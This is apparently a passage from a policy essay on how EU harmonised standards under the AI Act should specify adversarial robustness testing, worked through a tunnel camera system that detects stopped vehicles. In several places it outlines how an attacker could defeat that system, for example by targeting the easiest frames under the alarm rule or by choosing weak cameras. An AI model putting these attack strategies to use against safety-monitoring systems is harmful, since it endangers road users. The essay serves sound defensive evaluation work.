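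The limit on changes depends on the attacker. For the intruder, the provider could use the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. But an intruder with full control of the video could replace it with an old recording of an empty road. Ordinary network security has to prevent that, and prEN 18282 leaves such measures to other standards. The printed pattern needs a different limit, such as a maximum area of one square metre, because it changes a few pixels a lot. The pattern also has to work from several distances and in the tunnel's lighting.

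The standards also have to settle which metric to use. Suppose the software raises an alarm when it detects a stopped vehicle in at least 10 of 30 consecutive video frames. If an attack makes it miss the vehicle in 15 of every 30 frames, the failure rate per frame is 50%, but the alarm still sounds. If another attack makes it miss the vehicle in 21 of every 30, only nine detections remain and the alarm does not sound. The failure rate per frame has risen from 50% to 70%, while the share of vehicles that the system misses has risen from 0% to 100%.

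Under the alarm rule, an attacker needs only 21 misses in each group of 30 frames, so trying to fool every frame equally wastes effort. An adaptive attack would concentrate on the frames that are easiest to change. A tester who ran even a very strong version of PGD on single pictures could therefore overestimate the security of the whole system.

An average across the tunnel can hide poor detection on individual cameras. Suppose the tunnel has 40 cameras and, under attack, the system still detects 90% of stopped vehicles on 38 of them but only 20% on the other two, perhaps because of an awkward viewing angle. The average is 86.5%, which might pass, but an attacker will choose one of the weak cameras. ISO/IEC allows an assessor to divide the data into regions and requires each part of the domain to meet its own threshold, but it does not require the assessor to treat each camera as a separate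 region.

The provider also has to decide whether human operators count as part of the system. Suppose the attack prevents the alarm in 400 of 1,000 test recordings, but the software flags 300 of those as unusual for an operator to check. The software has failed in 40% of the recordings, but the attack went completely undetected in only 10%. ISO/IEC accepts such organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness. The 10% figure is fair only if the provider also tests how often operators recognise the vehicle and how quickly they respond at night.

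No document gives a number for the threshold, and accident statistics can't be used to set one. An attacker can try patterns on a similar system at home and use the one that works, so an attack success rate of 10% does not mean that attacks will fail nine times out of ten. A limit on the delay before the alarm might be easier to justify. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 220 metres in ten seconds. The provider could work out how much warning drivers need and require that no tested attack delays the alarm longer than the tunnel's layout allows.

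The European standards also have to settle which version of a model to test. Roadside computers are often less powerful than the ones used for development, so they may run the model at lower numerical precision. ISO/IEC recommends but does not require checking whether the model still meets the robustness thresholds after such a change. For an attack test, the provider should attack the installed version directly.

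Finally, the provider needs rules for when to test again. A new model is an obvious reason, but new lamps, a repositioned camera or a paper describing a better attack could matter just as much. ISO/IEC requires the frequency to reflect the risk and notes that high-risk applications need more frequent assessments, but the provider still has to choose between, say, monthly and yearly tests.

For the same tunnel, a second provider might instead consider only the network intruder, count single frames, average the results across all the cameras and stop after one run of PGD. Both providers could document a reason for every decision. An authority would find it hard to compare their results, and harder still to show that the second provider had broken a rule.

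### The case for fixed tests

The standard could make these decisions itself by naming the attacks, fixing ε and the number of steps, and setting a pass mark. Buyers could then compare products, providers would know in advance what they had to achieve, and nobody could choose a weak attack to get a good score.

No organisation discussed here proposes one fixed test for every high-risk system, but several support parts of the idea. Vassilev and colleagues, in NIST's report, want standardised benchmarks because results from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give researchers a common procedure that needs no tuning. In its request, the Commission asks for objectively verifiable criteria where applicable, and the JRC wants specific standards.

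Legal certainty is an especially strong argument under the AI Act, because the presumption of conformity is more useful when everyone can agree on whether the provider followed the standard. If the standard only requires a "suitable" attack, an authority may decide years later that the one the provider used was not suitable.

The argument is even stronger if the tunnel provider assesses its own system. No notified body would then question a poor choice of attack, so a fixed test might be the only outside constraint on the provider before release.

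### The case for a justified process

Under the alternative approach, a standard sets out how to make and document the decisions but leaves them to the provider. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 does this for thresholds, and the headings of prEN 18282 suggest a similar approach to attacks. The Commission's request allows such standards.

Its supporters can point to the variety of high-risk systems. A pixel budget makes no sense for software that ranks job applications, and a list of jailbreak prompts would be useless for testing a system used in a tunnel. Even two camera systems may need different limits. *Lost in Vagueness* supports this part of the argument, arguing that the use case, the data and the model all affect which tests are relevant.

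Attacks also become outdated. JTC 21 did not send prEN 18282 to enquiry until May 2026, and any attack the draft names will be older still by the time Article 15 applies. The re-tests by Tramèr and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues show how misleading the results from a reused attack can be.

Developers can also optimise for a fixed test. If a standard had required 50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the dummy-output defence that Yu and colleagues broke would have passed comfortably.

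Defenders of fixed tests can reasonably reply that a standard could set different tests for images, text and tabular data, and that sector committees could add their own. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes something similar, with several layers of standards that take more account of context. Testers could also generate new adversarial examples for each assessment so that developers couldn't memorise them. Even an old test is better than none, because a model that a 2020 attack can still defeat in 2027 clearly has a problem.

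The replies don't fully solve the problem of adaptation. New images stop a model from memorising the answers, but they don't help if the attack is unsuited to the defence. More detailed standards would also require more work from committees already short of experts.

Process requirements have their own weakness, because writing a justification takes much less work than running a good test. The second tunnel provider could write a persuasive paragraph about why it considered only the network intruder. Authorities may demand the file later and fine the provider, but the system might have been watching the tunnel for years by then, and the authority would need its own experts to recognise a weak attack.

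### A minimum set plus an adaptive attack

The two approaches are more compatible than they seem, because a failed attack is weaker evidence that a system is robust than a successful attack is that it is vulnerable. A fixed test can therefore justify rejecting a system, but it is a poor basis for approving one.

Croce and Hein themselves presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, rather than the last word on robustness. A harmonised standard could use the same idea in five steps:

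1. Before testing, the provider records its threat model, metrics and thresholds, with reasons based on possible harm to people.
2. The provider runs a minimum set of attacks for the type of input. A test case counts as a success only if the system withstands all of them.
3. If the result misses the threshold, the provider has to improve the system and start again.
4. If the result meets the threshold, someone who did not build the system studies its defences and designs at least one attack against them.
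5. The provider reports the combined result of all the attacks, along with their settings, the time spent and the reason for stopping.

In the tunnel, the minimum set might consist of AutoAttack on single frames and a printed pattern that works from several distances. Suppose the alarm must sound in time in at least 70% of 1,000 attacked recordings. Under the minimum set, it does so in 740. The adaptive attack, which exploits the rule about 10 frames in 30, suppresses another 130 alarms, so the result drops to 61% and the system fails. It would have passed if only the fixed test were required, and the provider might have been allowed to stop at 74% under a process requirement alone.

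The main objection to the fourth step is its cost. A large company can hire a specialist for a month, but a firm with ten employees may struggle to afford one. The standard could scale the effort to the risk, so that a tunnel gets more attention than a system whose mistakes are easy to reverse. AI agents that design attacks are also making this work cheaper.

Assessors may also struggle to judge whether an adaptive attack was any good. A record of the hours spent is evidence of effort but not of skill. One possible check is to give the testers a second version of the system with a known weakness, without telling them what the weakness is. If they miss it, their failure to break the real system is little evidence that the system is robust. Finding it would be some evidence of skill, though they might still miss a different kind of weakness.

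JTC 21 would have to keep the minimum set of attacks up to date. The standard would have to list them in its own text, because the Commission's request does not let it rely on a reference to another standard. CEN and CENELEC plan for JTC 21 to start on the next version of each fast-tracked standard as soon as the first is published, so the committee could review the attacks then. Between editions, testers would have to rely on the adaptive attack to cover whatever the list had missed.
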